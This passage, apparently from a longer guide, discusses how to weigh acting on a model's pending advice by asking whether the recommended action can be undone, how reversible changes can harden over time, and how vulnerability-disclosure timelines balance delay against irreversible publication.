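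The difference comes almost entirely from *L*, so it is often most useful to ask first whether people can undo the action that pending advice recommends, and then how good the model's record is. The record hardly helps when the possible loss is very large. If an irreversible action could cause $10 billion of damage, and a clean record of 300 entries leaves up to a 1% chance of that, the expected loss could be as high as $100 million.

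An action that is reversible at first can become hard to undo. A team that moves to a new training method can go back after a week, but after a year the old code may no longer run and the people who understood it may have left. Many small steps can also add up to a change that nobody would have approved at once. Before acting on a pending entry, staff should set a date to review it and check that the change will still be reversible then.

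Doing nothing can also be a mistake, because when attackers are already using a flaw, each day of delay may do damage that no later patch can repair. Anthropic's disclosure policy therefore sets a target of seven days for such flaws. In ordinary cases, Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch is available before publishing the full technical details, to give users time to install it. It makes sense to demand more evidence and time before publishing instructions for an attack than before installing a patch, because publication cannot be undone, while a patch usually can.
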